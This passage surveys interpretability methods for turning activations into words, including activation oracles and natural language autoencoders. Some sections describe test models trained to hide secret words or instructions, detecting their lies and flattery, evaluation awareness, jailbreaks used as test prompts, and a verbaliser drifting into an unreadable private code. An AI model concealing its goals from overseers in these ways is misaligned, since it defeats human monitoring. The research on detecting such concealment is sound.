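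Some units are easier to understand from their effect on the output than from the inputs that activate them. EleutherAI found a feature in the biography classifier studied by Marks and colleagues that activated on unrelated function words and punctuation. Llama could not find a pattern in them without the information that the feature made the model more likely to produce "her", "she" and "herself". A label can also describe the inputs that activate a neuron without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI points out that a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences.

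Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed an intervention score:

S = average log p(label | text written with the feature changed) − average log p(label | text written normally)

The score is high if a language model finds the label much more likely after reading the altered text. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat the same few words, which are easy to label, so features are compared only at the same intervention strength. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem meaningless may just have had the wrong kind of label. *From Input to Output* (2026) tests both inputs and outputs by asking for a label that connects the texts that activate a feature with the tokens it makes more or less likely.

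For image models, researchers can remove a unit and measure which classes the model then recognises less accurately. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) did this in a network that recognises scenes. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts detected things typical of ski resorts. This is better evidence for the units' labels than overlap with marked pixels, because the network's performance depended on those units.

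### How much a score depends on the test

Chen found that some fuzzing tests can be answered very accurately without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a website that stores features and their labels, cuts its activating examples so that the token with the strongest activation is usually in the middle. On tests for 500 GPT-2 features, the rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and part of that reconstruction was uncertain. A rule that avoided the uncertain part by using only the number of marked tokens reached 0.969.

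There was no clear sign that the language models used the middle-token shortcut, and Chen did not show that the shortcut changes which features score best. The labels also contained real information. On texts cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This comparison is more informative than the accuracy of 0.838, because a good scorer could have reached that accuracy without the label.

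Van der Ben and colleagues examined how much scores change when researchers vary the source of the texts, the random sample of activating examples, the model that writes the labels, or the wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. When only the random sample changed, the top ten features by simulation or detection score overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much more stable, so they may still be useful for describing a whole dictionary, but a single high score is weak evidence for a particular label. Detection was the most stable test and fuzzing was unreliable throughout, although fuzzing had matched human ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' experiments.

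### From single units to a whole layer

In *Neurons to Words* (2025), Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger trained language models to describe many units at once. They studied a small network that recognises handwritten digits, whose first layer produces 1,568 numbers for each image. They converted these numbers into letters representing five levels of activation, from "z" for zero to "v" for very high. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, to read the letters and list the shapes in the image, such as one corner and two diagonals. The training data consisted of 15,000 artificial images and 100 digits the researchers had labelled by hand.

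Both models were 80% accurate on new artificial images. Real digits have no definitive list of shapes, so the researchers judged those descriptions themselves and considered 12 of Mistral's 20 correct. Mistral listed as many as 14 shapes for a single digit, but never more than four for an artificial image. The correct answers in training came from the images, not from a test of what the network used to recognise digits. Like a successful probe, the results therefore show that one can recover shapes from the first layer, but not that the network relies on them.

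## Asking a language model questions about activations

A transformer's layers work on lists of numbers, so researchers can feed a language model an activation directly instead of converting it into letters for the model to read as text, as Puglisi and colleagues did. Researchers using the direct method write a prompt containing a placeholder and an ordinary question. While the model processes the prompt, they put an activation from the target model at the placeholder's position, and the model answers the question in words. The answer is about the activations from one particular input, whereas a label for a neuron or feature is meant to hold for every input.

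### Reading activations without training

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used a chat model to describe its own activations without extra training, relying on its existing ability to repeat or summarise a message. They ran the model on a text and saved one activation. Then they ran it on a new prompt, such as a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message", replaced the activation at the placeholder with the saved one, and took the model's reply as the description.

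The model may also add things that have nothing to do with the activation. Once it has written "Mount Everest", it can easily continue with "is a popular tourist attraction". SelfIE therefore gives each word a relevance score:

relevance = p(word | prompt with the activation) − p(word | prompt without it)

Both probabilities are conditional on the words written so far. Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.40 with the activation and 0.001 without it, while "attraction", after "is a popular tourist", has a probability of 0.70 with it and 0.68 without. The scores are 0.399 and 0.02, so only "Mount" depends much on the activation.

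Chen and colleagues tested the method on stories from a text-based game by asking which of two states an object was in. The answers were right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, which is similar to the accuracy of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version, in which researchers can choose any prompt and layer, and can use a different model to read the activation. In one example, the descriptions of activations at the last word of "Alexander the Great" changed over successive layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander, so the model seems to identify the person gradually. On twelve tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, the method did significantly better than probes on six and about as well on five.

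However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the placeholder can add information. If an activation represents France and the prompt asks for the capital, the model can answer "Paris" even if the activation contains nothing about Paris. According to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), untrained methods are also unreliable because the reading model has not been adapted to the activations or taught to extract what they contain.

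### Training on questions with known answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses the shortage of activations with known contents by putting the answer to each training question in the target model's prompt. For example, the prompt might tell the target model to talk like a pirate before a user asks it about the weather. The verbaliser is given activations from this conversation, asked how the assistant will talk, and trained to answer "like a pirate". According to Barez and colleagues, another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers.

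Some of the training examples include activations only from the user's message, which comes after the instruction. The verbaliser then can't recover the instruction's words from the positions where they appeared, but attention may have carried information about the instruction to the later positions. *LatentQA* reports that the trained verbaliser recovered hidden instructions better than competing probes did. Barez and colleagues consider it uncertain how well such training carries over to other kinds of activation.

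### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a much wider range of questions, so that people could ask them about almost anything. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, usually with a small set of additional weights that training adjusts. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one question mark for each activation, and the question itself. At an early layer of the oracle, the program changes the numbers at each question mark:

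h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the question mark, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose h is (3, 4, 0, 0), with length 5, and v is (0, 6, 0, −8), with length 10. The program halves v to match the length of h and adds it to h, which gives (3, 7, 0, −4). The result would be the same if v were a hundred times longer, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the same early layer, activations became 100,000 times larger during training.

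The training data consisted of a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the text just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive | 336,000 | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Answer questions about the target model's instructions | 64,000 | Pan and colleagues' data |

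The first task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. The activations came from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. Training took 10 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 model organisms that play the game Taboo. Each is a copy of Gemma-2-9B trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. They give the target model the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", which it answers without revealing the word. They save its activations from the middle layer, one for each token, and put them at the question marks in the oracle's prompt, followed by "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle is right if it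 answers with the secret word. Neither prompt contains the word, and the oracle's training used only activations from the original Gemma, which had no secret word.

### Tests on models with hidden traits

The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that used the target model's internal states.

In another test, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama had learned to follow encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best existing method that used internal states. But Anthropic notes that prompting alone worked better than the oracle here at getting the model to reveal its instructions.

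The existing methods needed up to four steps and manual tuning for each task, while the oracle needed only one question. But the researchers wrote two questions per task and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model can't choose a question this way, because they have no correct answers to compare against. For the hidden instructions, GPT-4.1 also shortened the oracle's answers before grading.

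Oracles can also describe how fine-tuning changed a model. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same unrelated prompt, and gave the oracle the difference. A separate AI agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the training was about. Its guesses scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with the best existing method. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but not that the advice was harmful.

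More varied training data generally helped. Ten of the twelve combinations of model and test had their best result with all three kinds of data. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the researchers trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. One trained only on the yes-or-no questions and the questions about instructions, while 60% of the other's examples were text prediction. The second did better on most measures, although it had fewer question-answering examples.

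The same trend appeared when the researchers taught target models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open-weight models, the oracle's accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food rose from about 5% without training to 14% with all the data. When asked directly, the target models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly, but they did little better than guessing on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been clearly represented in their activations.

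*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the training procedure with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting oracle was between 84% and 93% accurate on three kinds of yes-or-no question that were not in its training data. The method therefore seems reproducible, at least for simple classification.

### Vague answers and leading questions

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong, and answer even when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that answers were often too vague to disprove. An answer such as "the model is checking its reasoning" could be true of almost any maths problem. The paper also reports that asking for specific details led to confident hallucinations.

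Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured how much the wording of a question matters. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo then took activations from the part of 16 responses where the model recommended walking, which should have made the answer easy to find, and asked an oracle about them in three ways:

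| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

Jo suspects that the last question worked best because it most resembled the oracle's training data. Someone who tried only the first question could easily have concluded that the activations did not contain the answer.

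But a question that names the options also lets the oracle use them to make up an answer. When Jo asked the walk-or-drive question about activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and computer code, the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. "Drive" is therefore weak evidence that the target model is about to say it. "Walk" is more informative, because the oracle gave that answer for 10 of the 16 responses just before the target model made its recommendation, compared with 4 of the 23 unrelated cases. The experiment covers only one small model, one question and one layer, but the same check on unrelated text would be useful for any question. For example, asking for "the secret word" will probably produce a word even if the target model has no secret.

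*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 30% when the target model is flattering the user and 10% when it isn't. It will answer "no" every time and be right half the time if the two cases are equally common, but its probabilities still separate them perfectly. On the paper's test for flattery, the original oracle was 50% accurate, but it gave "yes" a higher probability for a flattering response than for an ordinary one about 83% of the time.

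The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options swapped and averages the results. This removes the effect of preferring the last option, but not the effect of preferring one of the words.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't always help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports asking an oracle whether eight model organisms had responded truthfully. Each model organism had its own threshold, set so that the oracle wrongly flagged 2% of true responses. The oracle caught between 13% and 99% of the lies told by seven of the model organisms, but only 6% (18 of 282) of those told by the eighth. One possible reason is that the oracle was trained on the original model's activations, which differ slightly from those of the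 model organisms.

An oracle's failure to report a concept is poor evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and the oracle's ability to put it into words. An oracle can also report a conclusion that the target model hasn't reached. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but hasn't drawn that conclusion. An oracle might put the clues together itself and report that the model thinks the user is Irish.

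### Better training and AObench

Bauer and colleagues trace some of the vagueness to Pan and colleagues' data. The correct answers in that data come from the target model's instructions, but the activations may not contain enough information to recover those answers. When they don't, the oracle learns to guess or to give an answer general enough to be right.

Their replacement uses reasoning written by the target model. Another language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. For instance, the second part might show that the target model is about to abandon an approach it has just used. The activations may still not contain the answer, because the model that writes the questions works only from text.

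Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests, to measure the effect. In some, the oracle has to name a secret word or predict whether the target model is about to revise its reasoning. Others check whether its answers are specific, or whether it confuses the subject of a text, such as ice cubes, with something unrelated, such as hen houses. One uses activations from identical words in different contexts to test whether the oracle's answers change with the context.

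The original training method scored 0.244 on a scale where guessing scores 0. Replacing only Pan and colleagues' data raised this to 0.310. The researchers also used more text written by the target model, took activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and added the activations at greater strength. All the changes together raised the score to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucinations increased with the new data, perhaps because specific answers are easier to get wrong, then decreased as the researchers made the other changes. The researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that their oracles still hallucinate often. The language models that graded the open-ended answers were also inconsistent.

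Giving an oracle more activations helped as well. On questions about why the target model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score was slightly better than that of an ordinary model given the same question and the full text. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for specific tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The main advantage of an oracle is probably that people can ask it questions for which they have no probe.

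Users can also ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree. In one Taboo test, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were correct. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers for each question and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. This method answered 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. For every 1,000 questions, it would reduce the number of wrong answers from about 534 to 11, but also the number of correct answers from about 466 to 183.

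Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, using secret words and four oracles. When the user can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise, agreement among twenty answers gave the best estimates. The probability of a single answer can work equally well and takes much less compute, but users need some examples with known answers to adjust it. Agreement is less informative when an oracle has a default answer, because an oracle that nearly always answers "drive" will give consistent answers whatever the activations contain.

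### Readers limited to a few concepts

An oracle's answer comes with no indication of what in the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to solve this by splitting the verbaliser in two. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a decoder answers the question using only those concepts. The encoder computes

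a′ = W_emb × TopK(W_enc × a + b)

where a is the activation. The part in brackets gives every concept a strength, TopK keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts them into a list of numbers that the decoder can use. The encoder has no access to the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on unlabelled web text. The target model processed 32 tokens, the encoder received the activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens from the concepts. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

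With enough training, the decoder predicted the user's gender and age about as accurately as a LatentQA verbaliser with access to the full activations, even though the decoder's training did not cover either attribute. In some other tests, the limit of 16 concepts did remove useful information. Huang and colleagues used several kinds of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it would normally refuse, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. For one jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the rate at which the decoder identified the harmful request. When another jailbreak framed the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified it 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. Here too, the answers depended on how the question was phrased. The researchers tried three versions of the question and reported the best result for each method and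 jailbreak, so the rates may be higher than a user would get with a single question.

Users can check an answer by looking at which concepts were active. Huang and colleagues generated the concept labels automatically, so the labels can be as vague or wrong as those for other features. The labels also don't always make the answer easy to follow. In one example where the user was male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

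In another test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 50 harmful requests and usually gave the user's safety as its reason. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. They treat this as independent support for the decoder's answers, but the label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active for reasons unrelated to the law. The wording of the question also suggested that the assistant might be worried about itself.

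The decoder's account of an arithmetic mistake has better evidence behind it. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons mentioned dates or times. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. In earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, which suggests that the model was partly processing the numbers as dates.

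## Translating activations into text and back again

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, and they don't know most of what an activation contains. A translator would have the same problem with a language that had no dictionary, bilingual speakers or translated texts. Researchers can still define a good translation by its effect. It might be one that leads a listener to the same beliefs as the original message, or one that a second model can use to rebuild the original.

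### Messages that lead to the same beliefs

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of neural networks that play cooperative games by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross the same intersection without colliding. During training, the networks develop their own code, which the paper calls neuralese. They might be sending their coordinates, or only signalling when they enter and leave the intersection, and a person can't tell which from the numbers alone.

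People can play the same games in English, but this doesn't produce a set of matching translations. A person and a network in the same situation may follow different strategies, so their messages may mean different things. Andreas and colleagues instead treat two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Let s be a possible situation of the sender, and o what the listener can observe. The score for translating message z as z′ is the average, over the contexts where the messages are likely, of

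Σₛ p(s | z, o) × log( p(s | z, o) / p(s | z′, o) )

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two messages produce identical beliefs and grows as the beliefs differ more. The best translation of a neuralese message is the English message with the lowest divergence.

The paper illustrates this with a game about shapes. In a slightly more concrete version, the speaker has in mind a large triangle, a small octagon or a large hexagon. One language has a word for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. A listener who hears "hexagon" is certain that the speaker means the hexagon. A listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon and the octagon a probability of 50% each, so the divergence is log(1/0.5), or 0.69. A listener who hears "few" gives the hexagon a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and "many"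 is the better translation of "hexagon".

But "few" can be more useful. If the listener only has to say whether the shape is large, "few" always leads to the right answer for a hexagon, because the listener wrongly thinks of the large triangle. A translator trained only to win the game would choose it. Andreas and colleagues reject it because they want people to form true beliefs about the network, and they prove that this sacrifices only a limited amount of reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the average divergence is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D). The loss is therefore at most 0.2 when D = 0.02, but the bound is uninformative when D = 0.69, because √(2D) is then above 1, the largest possible loss.

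To translate the driving messages, the researchers recorded close to 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages. They tested the translations on a simple model of a human listener, which agreed with real people 77% of the time. Given a translated message and two possible situations, this model picked the right situation 57% of the time. It scored 77% with messages that people had written, 50% with random translations, and 45% when the translation was the English message that people most often send in the same situations. Translation worked better in simpler games about identifying a colour or a bird.

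This method can choose only from messages that people sent while playing the same game as the network. No person does the job of a language model's middle layers, so there are no human messages to choose from for an ordinary activation.

### A verbaliser and a reconstructor

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the human listener with a reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. They credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, at about the same time. Like the NLA, it uses reinforcement learning to train a verbaliser and a reconstructor together. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023.

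Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model, which stays unchanged, and the verbaliser is a full copy. Like an oracle, the verbaliser receives the activation at a placeholder in its prompt; here, the activation replaces the placeholder's embedding. The program first scales the activation to a fixed length, usually much longer than a normal embedding. The researchers suspect that a long vector passes through the verbaliser's early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can process it. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs.

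The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from, which for most of the Claude NLAs is about two-thirds of the way through. It processes the description, and a learned linear map turns the numbers at its last token into an estimate of the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the real activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the estimate. As with the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, this scaling removes any information in the activation's length.

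Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always output the average would have an FVE of 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would have an FVE of 1. If the average reconstruction error is 0.15 and the activations' variance around their average is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

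### Why training starts with written summaries

Training is unstable when the verbaliser and reconstructor both start as plain copies of the target model. The verbaliser has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs, the FVE rose even as the text became garbled, so the reconstructor had evidently learned to use text that no person could read.

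Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised stage called the warm start. They cut texts off at random points and save the target model's activation at the last token. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. For example, one passage about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary mentioned the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the name of the dynasty. They train the verbaliser to write such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to estimate the activations from the summaries. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

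Claude writes its summaries from the text, without access to the activation, so they are only guesses about what the target model represents. They also set the format of the descriptions, which persists through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much of the summaries' content remains after reinforcement learning. The researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every summary for an NLA of Qwen2.5-7B. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably repeated it. The sentence disappeared within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, probably because it used some of the 150 tokens allowed and carried no information about the activation. Reinforcement learning can thus remove useless text, but it also reached a high final FVE when the summaries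 were deliberately false (0.68, compared with 0.70 for ordinary ones).

### How the two models learn together

After the warm start, training needs only activations. In each step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each description. Training then updates both models.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The real activation is available, so the program can calculate how to adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce the error.

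The program can't calculate the verbaliser's update in the same way, because the verbaliser affects the error only through the words it samples. The program instead trains the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as the reward. For NLAs of open-weight models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, a method that compares several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions have errors of 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25, the average error is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.035, so the best description scores +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the other two 0. The update makes the best description more likely and the worst less likely.

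The two updates happen in parallel. The reconstructor's update doesn't change the verbaliser, and the verbaliser's update treats the reconstructor as fixed for that step.

A further term penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence between the probabilities it now gives to words and those it gave before reinforcement learning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives this term a weight of 0.01. The penalty discourages garbled text, which would have been very unlikely after the warm start, but it cannot rule out a private code between the two models.

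The penalty doesn't reward good writing either, and text quality fell steadily during Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training runs. One cause may be that they used a logarithm of the error in the reward. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training but produced clearer text at the same FVE.

The verbaliser could also get a good reconstruction by copying the target model's input. Descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences, but they are under 500 tokens and the inputs are longer, so a complete copy would not fit.

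### Reconstruction quality and cost

The NLAs in the original paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. Developers outside Anthropic have obtained similar figures. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, the developer ceselder reports an increase from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps.

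FVE is more useful for following one NLA through training than for comparing NLAs of different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information.

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Training Karvonen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter oracle took less than a sixth as many chip-hours, though on newer chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to describe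 in full.

The advantage of a verbaliser is that nobody has to know what to ask. Its prompt is always the same and names no possible answers, so it can't suggest one as Jo's walk-or-drive question did. If a description mentions that a user seems to be Russian, that idea didn't come from the prompt, but it could still be wrong because verbalisers also confabulate.

### Steering a model by editing a description

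The reconstructor can also turn a person's words into a change in the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

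Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then changed the real activation to

h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. To continue with the toy activation (0.8, −0.5, −0.4, −0.1), suppose the reconstructor produces (0.7, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1) from the original description and (0.7, −0.2, −0.2, 0.3) from the edited one. The difference is (0, 0.3, 0, 0.4). With α = 0.5, the activation becomes about (0.8, −0.19, −0.4, 0.31). The reconstructor was wrong about the first and third numbers, but by the same amount both times, so those errors cancel.

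When α was 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The edit to Opus 4.6 may therefore have been at the wrong layer, or the plan may have been spread over several positions.

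Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", steering might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because the edit did not mention the answer the model should give. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered at a single token of the system prompt. Odd answers became much more common, and increased more than they did with a random vector. However, the behaviour itself changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

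These results show that the reconstructor gives words roughly their ordinary meaning. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because the reconstructor might produce much the same direction from "rabbit" to "mouse" whatever the target model was representing.

### Editing how a model reasons

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often interrupt it with a check that starts with a word like "Wait" or "But". In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used edited descriptions to reduce these checks. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B and used the 35 suitable checks in one correct solution to a competition problem. The verbaliser described the activation just before each check. The last paragraph of a description predicts what comes next, so Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed prediction that the solution would continue.

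Before combining the edits, Vitenko tested individual ones on other solutions. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began with an expression of doubt.

| Added to the activation | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

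Each edit changed the next paragraph as its wording suggested, at least where there was room for a change. Vitenko then averaged the 35 differences into one direction and added it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. This no longer requires the NLA, so it takes little compute.

| Questions | Accuracy without steering | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
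| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |

Random vectors did not shorten the answers, so the effect depends on the direction. The direction also worked in larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters, after Vitenko fitted a linear map to each model and adjusted the strength. It cut token use on MATH problems by 30% to 35% at every size, but lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 points. This is probably because hard problems need more of the checks the model makes. Even in the solution Vitenko used to build the direction, one "Wait" came after the model had calculated an area as 624 when the problem gave it as 288.

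Asking the model to be concise saved 34.9% of tokens on GSM8K with almost no change in accuracy. On the questions the model did not reliably solve, this request raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while steering left it about the same. Vitenko didn't test whether hand-written text would work as well as edited descriptions. This comparison would be useful because the NLA had an FVE of 0.63 on web and chat text but only 0.30 on reasoning.

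### Reading several layers and positions

An ordinary NLA describes one layer at one position, so it can miss relevant information elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested it on Taboo game models, which each conceal a secret word. For six of the words, the verbaliser worked better on activations from an early layer, although it had trained only on layer 24. They then trained a version that receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 together. This version did better on those six words and on concepts the researchers had artificially added at layer 12, and about as well or better on the other tests. Its reconstructor still estimates only layer 24, because estimating more layers brought no clear benefit.

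Bazzani and Mossing included earlier positions by adding a weighted average of all the preceding activations at layer 24, with weights that depend on the current activation. This made the descriptions better at revealing when a passage of prose had been written, but had little effect elsewhere. Giving the verbaliser 12 neighbouring activations directly had a similar benefit but encouraged copying. The descriptions from this 12-activation NLA shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the input on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Much of its reconstruction could therefore come from quoting, since a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the input, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the 12-activation NLA.

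Averaging can also reduce the number of descriptions needed to cover a long transcript. With one description for every 64 tokens, a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs 157 descriptions instead of 10,000. Whether this loses information depends on how many tokens the model spreads that information across. References to a secret word were concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider averages made the word harder to find. When the model was making up a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, and wider averages helped until they extended beyond that passage. Bazzani and Mossing trained a further version on averages of up to 256 positions, which was better at recovering both secret words and added concepts from wide windows.

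The best overall method combined several layers, the weighted average of earlier positions, and a short final phase that rewarded accurate claims. It beat the ordinary NLA on most tests.

### Describing the difference between two models

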